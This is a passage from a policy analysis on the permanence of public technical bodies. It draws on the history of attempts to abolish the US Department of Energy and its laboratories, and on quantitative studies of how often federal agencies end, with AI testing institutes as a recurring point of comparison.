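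One argument is that making a public technical body hard to close is undemocratic, because it lets voters decide for people who are still too young to vote. Suppose Congress gives an AI testing body a permanent statute in 2027. Under the Senate's 60-vote rule, 41 senators could keep that statute in force ten years later, even if the president, the House and the other 59 senators wanted to repeal it.

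Critics also argue that protected bodies outlive their purpose. Spencer (2025), in *Why Cutting the Department of Energy's Budget Is a Good Thing*, notes that the department grew out of a 1970s fear that the United States was running short of energy. Since energy turned out to be plentiful, he asks why the country still needs the department, though he values its clean-up work and advanced science and does not call for its closure. One could ask the same about the renewable energy laboratory in Colorado, which also grew out of the 1970s energy crisis. Its defenders would answer that solar power now has other uses, such as limiting climate change. But critics complain that an institution's defenders always find a new reason to keep it when the old one goes.

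The third argument applies best to AI. Nobody knows what kind of testing body governments will need in five years, and members of Congress who want government testing already disagree about whether NIST or the National Security Agency should do it. A permanent statute would settle both questions early and make a mistake hard to correct.

Officials who have criticised the AI institutes have mostly raised specific objections rather than opposed their existence. Howard Lutnick complained about censorship and regulation but kept the US institute open. The British minister Feryal Clark preferred existing regulators, which is a reason not to make the UK institute a regulator but doesn't justify closing it.

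### Galvin's criticism of the laboratories

Critics can also cite people who wanted to keep the laboratories. Most members of Robert Galvin's task force had no long connection with the laboratories or the Department of Energy. Their report, the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995), concluded that the laboratory system was too big for the work it had. After the Cold War, the laboratories were looking for "new missions", such as helping American industry compete, even though they still had plenty to do in weapons, energy, the environment and basic science. The task force thought it unrealistic for them to maintain their size this way, and called the idea that they could supply useful technology to a broad range of industries a "myth".

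This account of adaptation is much less flattering. A laboratory may take up new work because the country needs it or because the laboratory needs the money, and its director may find it hard to tell which. But the laboratories were not solely to blame. Physics Today reported that the Clinton administration itself wanted to push them into industrial partnerships, which the task force opposed.

The task force also criticised how the government managed the laboratories. Contractors were supposed to run them, but Congress and the department supervised so closely that the laboratories were effectively government-operated. An appendix gives about forty anecdotes of excessive oversight. Anecdotes can't show how common the problem was, but others found similar faults. GAO told Congress in its testimony *Department of Energy* that the laboratories lacked clearly defined missions and might be unprepared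 for future work.

Galvin's group wanted to turn most of the laboratories into one or more non-profit corporations, with trustees appointed by the president for staggered terms. The department would become a customer, paying for results without telling the laboratories how to get them (Yarris, 1995, *Galvin Task Force releases findings on DOE's national laboratories*). Congress would fund the laboratories for several years at a time, in amounts that fell over five years, and then decide whether to renew the funding. The group's members disagreed about including the weapons laboratories.

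When the Galvin task force asked laboratory staff how much this would save, their guesses ranged from 10 to 50 per cent. People who resent being supervised may well overestimate what the supervision costs. The task force also wanted regular comparisons between the laboratories and other research organisations, which could lead to closure, merger or expansion. But it warned against using its proposal as a "political pretext" to dismantle the system. It wanted the laboratories to keep justifying their funding, which is different from wanting a new president to be able to close them.

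### Fifty reviews

Twenty years later, the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories, which Congress had created in 2014, found many of the same faults. Its *Executive Report* (2015) counted more than 50 earlier commissions, panels, reviews and studies in four decades. Their criticisms and recommendations were strikingly similar, and none had led to comprehensive change.

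Critics of permanence argue that an institution in no danger of closing has little reason to reform. Another possible explanation is that the advice was impossible to follow. Issues in Science and Technology described the studies up to the 1990s as "a mountain of incompatible recommendations". The studies may still have agreed on some of the problems, since reviewers can agree that the department interferes too much and still disagree about whether to hand the laboratories to a corporation. The faults that the commission found also lay largely with the department and Congress, and threatening to close a laboratory would not obviously make either of them supervise it better.

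The commission visited all 17 laboratories and unanimously concluded that each did distinct and worthwhile work. It did not think there were too many, and it even defended having two that design nuclear weapons, because each could give a second opinion on the other's work.

The commission was less certain about cost. The laboratories employed about 55,000 people and received $14.3 billion in fiscal year 2014, according to the House Science Committee (2015). The commission found that overhead at the laboratories outside the weapons agency was comparable to overhead at 20 large research universities. But overhead is only part of the cost, and the commission admitted that it was hard to work out a fair price for research that often nobody else does. Critics can reasonably complain that if a laboratory has no competitors, outsiders can check how efficiently it runs its offices but will struggle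 to tell whether its research is worth the money.

The commission's advice got a fuller response than most. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz asked his advisers to comment on it, which they did in the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Task Force comments on the Final Report of the Commission* (2016). A month later the department published a formal reply, and Marshall (2016), in *Moniz lays out steps to fix ‘broken’ relationship with labs*, reported that Moniz was offering a remedy for the distrust the commission had found. The commission had feared that the next change of president would undo this kind of progress, because nothing made it permanent. In March 2017, six weeks after that change, three Heritage Foundation analysts were still asking the new secretary to reduce "bureaucratic micromanagement" at the laboratories.

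### Leaving the work to companies

In *DOE Reset*, Tubb, Loris and Spencer (2017) argue that the department should do research only if it serves a clear government purpose and private companies are not already doing it. Research on nuclear weapons and basic science would usually qualify, but work on better solar panels and smaller commercial reactors would not, because companies can profit from it. They argue that when the government funds such work, it favours some companies and technologies over others. They point out that businesses paid for 65 per cent of the $456 billion the United States spent on research and development in 2013. Spencer adds that public spending crowds out work that companies and universities could do.

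The 65 per cent figure shows that companies spend a lot on research, but not that they would pay for a particular project if their competitors could use the results for free. *Turning the Page* (2013), which Heritage wrote with ITIF and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, would keep the laboratories' main mission on research that the private sector does not do, so much of the dispute is only about which research that is.

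Libertarians would go further. The Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Congress* (2003) called on Congress to abolish the department, replace its research programmes with a tax credit, and privatize every laboratory except two of the three weapons laboratories. In another edition, Cato traced the problem with the department to "the very fact of its existence" rather than to how it was organised.

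In his Reason Foundation study, *Privatizing Federal Research and Development Laboratories*, Joseph Martino treated privatization as a way to save the laboratories. He argued that if Congress abolished an agency, its laboratories could carry on under a university, a group of companies that used their research, or their own staff. They would also escape shrinking federal budgets and civil service rules. His plan covered five agencies, including NIST, and he cited successful British privatizations. Britain has since taken the National Physical Laboratory back from a private manager.

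Privatization would suit some research better than it would suit testing. A private laboratory needs customers, and a company selling a battery additive or an AI model would rather pay for a favourable result. Martino's plan would free testers from politicians but could make them depend on the companies whose products they test.

### Replies to the critics

The democratic argument is weaker in the United States than in Britain, because Americans elect Congress as well as the president. If Congress stops a president from cutting a laboratory, one group of elected politicians has overruled another. In June 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright defended the administration's proposed cuts to the laboratories before a Senate committee. Senators from both parties objected, and AIP reported that Wright said he was "very open" to a bigger budget.

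Defenders of the laboratories also argue that expertise is quick to lose and slow to rebuild. The Obama administration gradually cut, and finally stopped funding, the department's programme on the health effects of low doses of radiation. Tubb and colleagues, writing for Heritage, wanted the next secretary to rebuild it because nuclear clean-up and emergency planning rely on such research. So even people who want governments to be free to end research can regret it when one does. Governments also cannot always predict when they will need expertise. The 2015 commission points out that the government called on the laboratories after the Fukushima reactor accident and during nuclear negotiations with Iran.

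Critics can reply that almost any body might be useful one day, so this argument would keep all of them open. The argument is strongest for skills that are hard to buy elsewhere, such as designing warheads. AI testers' technical knowledge goes out of date quickly, so a body that closed in 2026 and reopened in 2029 would need new methods anyway. Its greater loss would be security clearances and companies' willingness to share unreleased models.

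Some measurements also take longer than a presidency. The National Bureau of Standards tested a battery additive in its own power supply for ten and a half years. If the bureau had closed halfway through, another laboratory could have taken over the records but might not have kept the same batteries under the same conditions. Such long series matter less in AI, because a test that every new model passes is no longer very informative. Someone still has to keep the old tests and results, because without them nobody can tell whether this year's models are more dangerous than last year's. But a successor could take over that archive fairly easily.

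### Protecting findings without protecting the body

A legislature could leave a testing body easy to abolish and still make its findings hard to suppress, a distinction missing from most of these arguments. For example, the law might forbid officials to alter a result, or require the body to publish it within a fixed time unless a named official gives a written reason for delay. A new government could still close the body, but while the body was open, ministers could not quietly hold back a report that embarrassed a company.

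This answers much of the democratic argument. Voters can reasonably decide to stop paying for battery tests, but it is much harder to argue that an election entitles a commerce secretary to hide the results of tests voters have already paid for. Although Allen Astin had no legal security as the bureau's director in 1953, outside scientists could still confirm the bureau's finding. By contrast, the current bill to codify the US institute would protect the center but leave publication optional.

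Protecting a technical body's findings probably also requires some protection for the body itself, at least enough that ministers can't close it the week after a report they dislike. A director who knows that the government can close the body next month may soften a report without anyone asking. A rule against altering results wouldn't help, because there would be no earlier version to compare the report with.

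### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause, which ends a law, a power or a body on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it, offers a compromise. The body has statutory backing until that date, and then its supporters have to make their case again. Galvin's plan for renewable funding worked in much the same way. The 2015 commission wanted a small standing group to track whether anyone followed its advice, and suggested a sunset provision so that someone would regularly check whether the group was useful.

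Congress repeatedly renewed presidents' power to reorganise agencies, then let it lapse in 1984. Presidents probably lost little, since the final version already required both houses to approve their plans. The power could be restored, but those who want it back now have to win enough votes in Congress.

Unlike a legal power, a testing body employs people, and a scientist with an offer from an AI company has a good reason to take it as the end date approaches. Such departures could badly weaken the body before Congress votes. Its director may also avoid offending anyone in the last year. And Congress may let the body lapse simply because it is busy, so nobody could judge from a lapse whether the body was worth keeping.

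The timing of the clause also matters, because if it expired just after a presidential election, a new government would make the decision when it most wants to undo its predecessor's work. The codification bill would avoid this if it passed at the end of 2026. Its five years would end almost three years into a presidential term, after the president had had time to find out what the center does.

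## Why proposals to abolish the Department of Energy left the laboratories open

President Reagan asked Congress to abolish the Department of Energy in 1982, and members of Congress introduced bills to do the same in 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2001. The department and all of its large laboratories are still open. Whether this shows that the laboratories are very hard to close depends on what each bill would have done to them and why it failed. A bill that moved them to another department would hardly have threatened them.

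### Reagan's plan to move the laboratories

Reagan made the department a symbol of federal waste in his presidential campaign, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Do We Need a Department of Energy?* (1982). On December 17, 1981, he announced a plan to break it up. GAO later told a House subcommittee that the administration had argued that energy did not need its own cabinet department and that other agencies could take over the work.

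The Congressional Budget Office's *Analysis of the Proposed Reorganization of the Department of Energy* (1982) describes the plan, which would have divided most of the Energy Department's functions among four existing departments. The largest share of the research would have gone to a new agency inside the Commerce Department, the Energy Research and Technology Administration, which would also have designed, built and tested nuclear weapons.

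Reagan's plan to abolish the department posed little threat to the laboratories. In *Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Federal Energy Reorganization Legislation*, Reagan (1982) promised to keep the nuclear programmes intact and said use of the multi-purpose laboratories would continue "with little or no disruption to key programs". A draft of the bill, the *Federal Energy Reorganization Act of 1982* (1982), lists "continuity in vital programs and relationships" among its purposes. The conservative Heritage Foundation complained in *Reagan's Fading Energy Agenda* that the plan would cut few programmes and would mostly transfer them intact to Commerce.

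The laboratories might still have lost funding over time. The Congressional Budget Office warned that energy programmes would have less influence over the budget without a cabinet secretary. But it expected the reorganisation itself to save very little. The government would save at least $3 million a year, mainly on executives, and spend about $3 million once on moving staff and other administrative work. The department had spent almost $12 billion in 1981.

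The budget office had more serious doubts about putting nuclear weapons in the Commerce Department, which had little in common with weapons work and might struggle to review the weapons budget. It also thought it important that the weapons organisation keep the direct access to the president it had always had. It saw some sense in leaving weapons, physics and nuclear energy under common management, which the plan appeared to allow, because the same field offices supported all three.

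GAO's *Analysis of Energy Reorganization Savings Estimates and Plans* (1982) reports that members of Congress were also concerned about scattering the department's responsibilities. The administration hoped to make the transfers in fiscal year 1983 but had no detailed plan for carrying them out (GAO 1982). When GAO pointed this out, the White House budget office replied that GAO was concentrating on secondary matters and ignoring the real question of what the government should do about energy (GAO 1982).

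The Senate held four days of hearings on the bill between June and September 1982. The abstract of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Federal Energy Reorganization Act of 1982* (1982) records that the secretaries of defense, energy and commerce supported it, as did witnesses for manufacturers, while advocates of conservation and solar energy expressed concern. Congress did not pass the bill. No single objection clearly defeated it, but its supporters probably had little reason to fight for a plan that saved almost no money and ended few programmes.

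### The Republican bills of 1995 and 1997

The next attempt threatened the laboratories much more. A month after the 1994 elections, a group of newly elected House Republicans chose four cabinet departments to abolish, including Energy. On June 30, 1995, Todd Tiahrt of Kansas introduced the Department of Energy Abolishment Act with nearly 50 co-sponsors (*Saving Energy*, Government Executive, 1996). Senator Rod Grams of Minnesota sponsored a companion bill.

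Both bills would have turned the department into an "Energy Programs Resolution Agency" with three years to wind up its affairs. The model was the agency that had sold off the assets of failed savings institutions after the 1980s, according to the Heritage Foundation's *How to Close Down the Department of Energy*. The Oil & Gas Journal's *House Republicans Offer Plan to Dismantle DOE* (1995) reported that about two-thirds of the department's activities, including nuclear weapons work and clean-up, would have gone to the Pentagon. The plan would also have ended all fossil fuel research within three years, taking away most of the work of the federal centres in Pittsburgh and Morgantown, which later became part of the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

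Tiahrt's bill would have had a commission like the ones that closed military bases decide the future of the laboratories. He reintroduced it in 1997, and U.S. Congress' *Department of Energy Abolishment Act* (1997) sets out the procedure. The energy secretary would have had three months to list laboratories to reorganise, privatise or close. Seven commissioners would have reviewed the list and issued their own within 15 months of the law's enactment. The department would then have had a year to close the laboratories on the commission's closure list and 18 months to privatise others.

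Congress could have blocked the commission's recommendations only by passing, within 45 days, a joint resolution that rejected them as a whole. A senator therefore could not have saved one laboratory while letting the others close. The president could also have vetoed the resolution.

The 1997 bill covered 27 laboratories and research centres, including Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. A Pentagon official would have overseen whatever remained of these three after "reconfiguration, privatization, or closure (if any)". The bill also required the commission to preserve the laboratories' traditional role in national defense, so the commission would probably have kept much of the weapons work.

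The drafters seem to have expected resistance from the laboratories. Their proposal would have barred anyone who had worked for a laboratory or its operator in the previous five years from directing the commission's staff, and it would have limited staff from the department to a third of the total.

Jerry Taylor, an analyst at the Cato Institute, went further, telling a Senate committee in July 1995 that the government should privatise the national laboratories and create an independent agency for nuclear weapons. He estimated that his whole programme, which included selling the government's oil reserves and ending energy subsidies, would save about $10 billion a year, but called this a "back-of-the-envelope calculation".

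### The defeat of the 1995 campaign

In 1995, Senate majority leader Bob Dole endorsed abolishing the Department of Energy, and the House Budget Committee proposed it. Three former energy secretaries held different views, according to the American Institute of Physics' *House Subcommittee Considers Elimination of Energy Department*. Donald Hodel told a House subcommittee that Congress should abolish the department, and John Herrington thought it suitable for "downsizing, streamlining, or total elimination". James Watkins took no position on the department but said that only the federal government could do much of the laboratories' expensive basic research.

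The opponents included other Republicans. Pete Domenici of New Mexico chaired the Senate Budget Committee, which refused to follow its House counterpart. John Kasich, who chaired the House committee, said supporters would have to "fight some of our own people", according to the Los Angeles Times' *House GOP Task Force Unveils Plan to Dismantle Energy Dept* (1995). Defense Secretary William Perry strongly opposed moving the weapons programme to his department.

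President Clinton also opposed abolition. His energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, defended the department before congressional committees and offered cuts instead. The administration promised to save $14 billion over five years and halve the department's staff by 2000, partly by turning some of its agencies into separate bodies.

Some of these savings would have come at the laboratories' expense. Sternberg's *National Labs Resist GOP Assault* describes a campaign to save the department by shrinking and restructuring the laboratories. House appropriators also pressed for consolidation because they thought the department's laboratory structure was too large, according to the American Institute of Physics' *DOE FY1996 Budget Bill Goes To House Floor* (1995). The department and its laboratories therefore did not have quite the same interests, since O'Leary could have kept her department by giving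 up a few laboratories. In the end, Clinton signed a budget that kept the department near its 1995 funding.

At a Senate hearing on September 4, 1996, Tiahrt again argued that the department was inefficient and had strayed from its original energy mission, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Bureaucrats, Pols Spar on DOE's Future*. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government Debate over DOE* (1996) predicted that the bills would not pass that session and that their chances the next year would depend on the presidential election between Dole and Clinton, which Clinton won.

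The 1997 bill had 52 co-sponsors, all Republican, according to ProPublica's *Department of Energy Abolishment Act* (1997). They included Dick Armey and Tom DeLay, two of the party's leaders in the House, but the last major action on the bill came 13 days after Tiahrt introduced it. It went to six House committees, any of which could easily stall it. Perhaps the leaders were more interested in having voters see their names on the bill than in spending time passing it.

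Interest then declined. A bill introduced in April 1999 had 38 co-sponsors, again all Republican, but saw no action after May, according to ProPublica's *Department of Energy Abolishment Act* (1999). Another, introduced that June, had one co-sponsor, according to *Bill Summary & Status for the 106th Congress* (1999). A third was before the House in January 2001, when a committee asked the department for comments. LegiList's *Department of Energy Elimination and National Security Protection Act of 2001* (2001) records no later action. Outside Congress, the Cato Institute kept calling for abolition, but by 2025 the Heritage Foundation's Jack Spencer was asking only for budget cuts.

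### The security scandal of 1999

In March 1999, allegations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos caused a political scandal. Congress worried about both spying from inside the laboratories and attacks from outside, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOE Security* (1999). The scandal gave opponents of the laboratories a much stronger argument than waste, because a laboratory that could not keep nuclear secrets might be dangerous.

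But most of the blame fell on the department. In June *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, a report by the president's own advisers on foreign intelligence, called it "a dysfunctional bureaucracy that has proven it is incapable of reforming itself". The Congressional Research Service's review that October, *Department of Energy*, explains the complaint. Several security offices had overlapping duties, parts of the department did not communicate, and important information about the Los Alamos case got lost.

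Congress responded to the scandal by putting the weapons laboratories and plants under a new agency inside the department, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), rather than using it to revive the abolition bill introduced in April. The energy secretary could still direct the agency's head, but officials elsewhere in the department could not direct its staff. Supporters, such as Representative Mac Thornberry of Texas, wanted a clear chain of command from the secretary to the laboratories.

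Bill Richardson, then energy secretary, thought the arrangement would undermine his authority and said in August that he would probably recommend a veto. Forty-six state attorneys general feared it would weaken the states' control over hazardous waste at the sites. Representative John Dingell wanted to remove the limits on the secretary's powers, but the House rejected his motion on September 15 by 281 votes to 139. Because the new agency was part of the annual defense authorization bill, a veto would have been awkward.

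Clinton signed the bill on October 5 but called its provisions on the new agency flawed. He announced that, until further notice, Richardson would do the new administrator's job and could give department officials second posts in the agency. This undid much of the separation Congress had just voted for. Two weeks later Richardson told senators that Congress's plan was "unworkable". By then a House committee had set up a panel to press the administration to carry it out.

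The laboratories' scientists did face consequences. Congress required lie detector tests for about 5,000 people and suspended most visits from citizens of sensitive countries. The University of California risked losing its contracts to run Livermore and Los Alamos. The Congressional Research Service spoke to weapons staff that July and found that such measures might drive scientists away. But Congress changed who supervised the weapons laboratories and did not close any of them.

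### What the laboratories stood to lose

The table compares the main proposals with the creation of the NNSA.

| Proposal | Effect on the laboratories | How far it got | Recorded objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan's plan, 1981–82 | Transfer to the Commerce Department, largely intact | Senate hearings | Tiny savings; weapons work unsuited to Commerce; scattered responsibilities |
| Cato Institute, 1995 | Privatisation; separate weapons agency | Senate testimony | No separate debate |
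| Tiahrt and Grams bills, 1995–96 | Weapons work to the Pentagon; commission to recommend privatisation and cuts | Senate hearing | Opposition from Clinton, the Pentagon and some Republicans |
| Tiahrt's bill, 1997 | Commission could reorganise, privatise or close any laboratory | House committees | No recorded reason |
| House bill, April 1999 | Commission to privatise laboratories and reduce their number | House committees | No recorded reason |
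| NNSA, 1999 | Weapons laboratories under a new agency inside the department | Became law | Weaker secretary; environmental concerns |

Only Reagan's plan would clearly have kept all the laboratories. The later bills would have kept some, but nobody can say how many, because the commission they proposed never existed. It might have closed a few small centres and merged others, or recommended much smaller changes. A similar process had closed many military laboratories.

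These failures are therefore weak evidence of the laboratories' own strength. Reagan's bill posed little danger to the laboratories. The Republican bills posed more, but they also covered dams, oil reserves, radioactive waste and the weapons programme, so a member of Congress could have opposed them over any of these. None of the bills appears to have reached a vote of the full House or Senate. *Department of Energy* says that many of the department's functions would continue "in one location or another" whatever happened to it.

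### How the explanations fare

The need for an act of Congress protected the Department of Energy, but the laboratories would have stayed open even if Congress had passed Reagan's bill to abolish the department. Reagan had promised to abolish it, but in eight years in office he never got Congress to pass the act. In Britain, by contrast, Andy Burnham dissolved a department within days of taking office. In 1995, a hostile group in the House could not abolish the Department of Energy without the agreement of the Senate and the president. The department's protection was still limited, because Congress had shown in 1974 and 1977 that it would abolish an energy agency when it had a successor in mind.

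On the local jobs view, members from states with laboratories would resist abolition even when their own party proposed it. Domenici did so in 1995, but he framed his objections more broadly than New Mexico's interests, and he also cut the department's budget well below the administration's request. Another Republican chairman, Mark Hatfield of Oregon, strongly opposed the plan to sell a federal power agency in the Pacific Northwest, so some of the regional opposition was about electricity rather than laboratories. Local jobs can't explain why Reagan's plan failed, because it would have left most of the laboratories' jobs where they were.

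H.R. 87, introduced in January 1995, would have created a laboratory commission, according to the Congressional Record's index entry for the *Department of Energy*. It dealt only with the laboratories, not Tiahrt's other targets, and it did not become law either. Its failure is better evidence for the local jobs view than the failure of the abolition bills, although Congress fails to pass most bills, including harmless ones.

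The record contains little about the role of contractors. Contracts would probably make a change of owner easier, since the staff could keep the same employer. Reagan's promise of "little or no disruption" is consistent with that, but nobody had to keep it. Contracts could also have made the laboratories easier to privatise, because a company or university already ran them. In 1999 the University of California was an obvious target for punishment, which fits the idea that Congress can blame an operator and keep the laboratory. But Congress put more effort into reorganising the department than into replacing the university.

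The view that their weapons work protected the laboratories fits the evidence best. Reagan, Tiahrt and the Cato Institute all wanted to abolish the department, but each proposed moving the weapons programme elsewhere. In 1999 a scandal at a weapons laboratory led Congress to create an agency to oversee such laboratories. The weapons also protected the department, because Commerce seemed the wrong place for them and the Pentagon did not want them. The 1997 bill is a partial exception, because it would have let a commission close a weapons laboratory. Its sponsors evidently thought the country needed the work but not necessarily all three laboratories.

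The idea that the department survived by adapting fits the events of 1995 well. O'Leary offered to make the department much smaller, and she gave it a new mission statement that covered the environment and economic competitiveness as well as energy and defense. When GAO compared the department's traditional missions with its current functions that August, it found no overlap. But Clinton's opposition to abolition and Domenici's influence in the Senate might have been enough to save the department without her reforms, and there is no record of a comparable effort when it survived Reagan's plan. GAO's finding could also support the critics, who thought the department had spent 15 years looking for something to do.

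Government Executive reported in 1996 that no other agency had come forward to claim the laboratories, a problem that none of the five explanations covers. The National Science Foundation seemed a logical owner, but it mostly gives grants, and running large laboratories would have changed it completely. Representative Robert Walker of Pennsylvania suggested a new Department of Science but found little support and never introduced a bill. A department is much easier to abolish when other agencies want its work, as several now want the work of AI testing.

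## What studies of hundreds of agencies show about survival

Congress never abolished the Department of Energy, but one case is little evidence of how often governments close the agencies they create. Political scientists have tried to measure this by listing hundreds of American agencies, including ones that no longer exist, and recording how long each lasted.

### How many agencies end

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, tested the common opinion that government agencies hardly ever die. He looked at organisations inside the executive departments in 1923 and 1973, 421 in all, and found that 27 had ended. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, puts that at about 15 per cent of the organisations that existed in 1923.

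Kaufman's method made agencies look safer than they were. An agency that the government opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 appears on neither of his lists. The agencies of 1923 had already survived their early years, and many did work that no government could easily drop. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) points out that Kaufman admitted his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity".

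*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) avoids much of this bias by starting from the agencies that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997, including short-lived ones. Of these 426 agencies, 251, or 59 per cent, had ended by the close of 1997. The article gives the share as 62 per cent, but Lewis gave it as 59 per cent two years later.

### From a share to a yearly risk

Kaufman followed his agencies for fifty years and Lewis followed some of his for only a few, so their totals are hard to compare directly. They can be compared using the termination hazard, the chance that an agency that has survived so far will end in the next year.

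Lewis's data imply a yearly risk of termination about twelve times as high as Kaufman's. In Kaufman's study, 85 per cent of agencies survived fifty years. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly chance of survival is the fiftieth root of 0.85, or about 0.9968, which means a 0.32 per cent risk of termination. Lewis's 426 agencies were open for a combined 6,550 years and had 251 terminations, or 3.8 per cent a year. After ten years, 97 of every 100 new agencies would still be open at Kaufman's rate, compared with 68 at Lewis's.

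A constant rate fits some organisations well. *The mortality of companies*, an analysis of more than 25,000 listed North American firms between 1950 and 2009, finds that a firm's yearly risk hardly depends on its age. A constant rate fits government bodies less well. Boin and his colleagues traced the 63 federal organisations that Franklin Roosevelt's government set up between 1933 and 1936, at the start of the New Deal. By 2007, 47 of them had ended. All 63 together had operated for 1,854 years, so the average yearly risk of ending was 2.5 per cent. At that constant rate, 28 per cent would have lasted fifty years, close to the actual figure of 32 per cent. But 77 per cent would have lasted ten years, and only a little over half did, so the average greatly understates the risk these agencies faced when they were new.

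The hazard can fall with age even if no agency becomes safer. Suppose that half of all new agencies have a 10 per cent yearly risk of termination, the other half have a 1 per cent risk, and neither risk changes. The average risk in the first year is 5.5 per cent. After twenty years most of the high-risk agencies have gone, and the average among the survivors is 2.2 per cent. The national laboratories' long record could reflect this sorting just as easily as anything they gained with age.

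### Hostile governments and statutes

Lewis found that agencies were in the most danger when their opponents took power. An agency's hazard of termination was about 67 per cent higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created, though the standard error implies a range from about 20 to 135 per cent. The hazard also roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress, and it more than tripled when complete control of the government had passed from one party to the other.

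A new president, regardless of party, had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. So a change of administration seems to matter mainly when it brings in people who disliked the agency from the start.

Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those that the executive created. Kaufman had found no difference between the two. Having a separate line in the budget, which Lewis used as a rough sign of size, made no clear difference to survival.

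Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found that turnover had a similar effect on programmes, which can end while the agency that runs them stays open. They followed all 2,059 federal domestic programmes that began between 1971 and 2003. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that Congress cut, changed or ended programmes more often after control had switched between the parties. They write in their abstract, quoted in Good Authority's *The Policy Consequences of the 2010 Election*, that the partisan make-up of Congress strongly affected how long programmes lasted and how large they were.

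The New Deal agencies fit this less well, and evidently a party in power does little to protect its own agencies once it thinks their work is done. Of the agencies that ended, 83 per cent did so while Democrats, who had created them, held both the presidency and Congress. About half of the 63 were gone within twelve years, before a Republican president or Congress could have closed them. Eight were relief organisations for the unemployed and the poor, which lasted eight years on average and lost their purpose as the Depression ended.

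### Age and budget deficits

Political scientists used to disagree about how age affects an agency's chance of survival. Anthony Downs and Theodore Lowi thought that agencies become safer as they gather clients and supporters. Theories of agency design imply that agencies become less safe with age, because the coalition that created an agency protects it at first but eventually breaks up.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed that an agency's risk of being closed rises and then falls as it ages. Politicians learn about an agency mainly from occasional failures and scandals. Closing it is costly and hard to reverse, so they wait until they have seen enough trouble to be fairly sure. New agencies are therefore quite safe, agencies a few years old are in the most danger, and those that keep avoiding trouble may last indefinitely.

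They tested this on 398 of the agencies in Lewis's data, leaving out temporary ones. The unadjusted risk of termination peaked at about five years. Models that adjusted for party control, war and other factors put the peak between five and twelve years, and they favour twelve in their conclusion. In another model, which estimated each year of age separately, the odds of termination in the fifth year were about twice those in the first. That difference would not be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the evidence for the early rise is weak. The evidence for the later fall is better, because the risk at several ages between nine and sixteen was clearly below the risk at five.

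Studies of programmes and laws have found similar patterns. According to a summary from the Niskanen Center, Berry and his colleagues found that in each year of its first decade, a programme had a 4 to 5 per cent chance of changing or ending, including about a 1 per cent chance of ending outright. Programmes that lasted about ten years were much more likely to continue unchanged. The same summary cites a book by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who found that a law's chance of repeal also rises at first.

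Carpenter and Lewis found, more surprisingly, that governments closed fewer agencies when they had large deficits. They think this is because closing an agency costs money in the short run, for severance pay and moving its work elsewhere, and often saves little later. Hazel O'Leary made much the same argument to Congress in 1996 when she defended the Department of Energy. Governments with money to spend may also create big new agencies by merging old ones, which are then counted as terminated. When Carpenter and Lewis allowed for the number of new agencies each year, the effect of deficits shrank, and in one of their three models it was no longer significant.

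### Why the studies disagree

The table sets the studies side by side. The last column is an average that treats bodies of all ages alike.

| Study | Bodies | Share that ended | Average yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | Organisations of 1923, followed to 1973 | 15% | 0.3% |
| Lewis (2002) | 426 agencies created 1946–97 | 59% | 3.8% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 agencies, without temporary ones | 57% | 3.6% |
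| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal organisations, followed to 2007 | 75% | 2.5% |
| Berry, Burden and Howell, as summarised by the Niskanen Center | Federal domestic programmes, over 20 years | 15% | 0.8% |

Some of the spread comes from what each researcher counts as a death. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all changed, even if most of its staff carried on, but not if it only changed its name or moved whole to another department. He records four terminations when the government merged four narcotics agencies into the new Drug Enforcement Administration, though supporters of drug enforcement got what they wanted. The Bureau of Mines, by contrast, lost most of its staff and functions. Boin and his colleagues also count mergers as deaths, and treat an organisation that splits in two as dead.

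*Organizational Demography* describes a stricter view, held by some scholars, that even a new name can end one form of an organization and begin another. Its example is the Dutch air traffic authority, whose new name in 1998 reflected a more international role. By that standard, the US institute has already ended twice and the UK institute once, though both have survived by Lewis's rule.

Definitions also make it hard to compare governments with companies. Glor (2013) expected companies to have the highest death rate of any organisations, but a review of 33 studies found the highest rate in the US federal government. Yet half of all listed companies disappear within about a decade, which implies a yearly risk of nearly 7 per cent, well above Lewis's figure for agencies.

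Lewis's results don't directly describe the national laboratories, because he left out research institutions, including NASA's contractor-run Jet Propulsion Laboratory. His list would count the Atomic Energy Commission and its successor, the Energy Research and Development Administration, as two terminations but omit the laboratories that passed from one to the other. He also left out offices too small to be listed in the government's official manual, and a $10 million centre inside a larger agency could easily be one of them.

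The hardest problem is that governments choose which agencies to protect by law. Lewis argued in 2004 that Congress limits a president's control over an agency when it expects to disagree with that president or a later one. A majority in Congress therefore already cares about such an agency, and might defend it even without the statute. If so, the finding that a statute halves the risk overstates the law's effect, because some of the reduction comes from congressional support. The finding could also understate the law's effect, because Congress may save its strongest protections for agencies that it expects presidents to attack.

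Researchers could separate the two effects by measuring each agency's support, but Carpenter and Lewis note that this might take a separate observation for each of more than 6,500 years of agency life. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four* (2012) looks more closely at a smaller group, comparing four agencies that Congress tried to close. The Civil Aeronautics Board, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Office of Technology Assessment closed, while the National Endowment for the Arts survived. It argues that an agency is harder to close when it has an active network of supporters. This resembles Carpenter's theory of reputation, though four cases can't show how well such support protects an agency compared with a statute.

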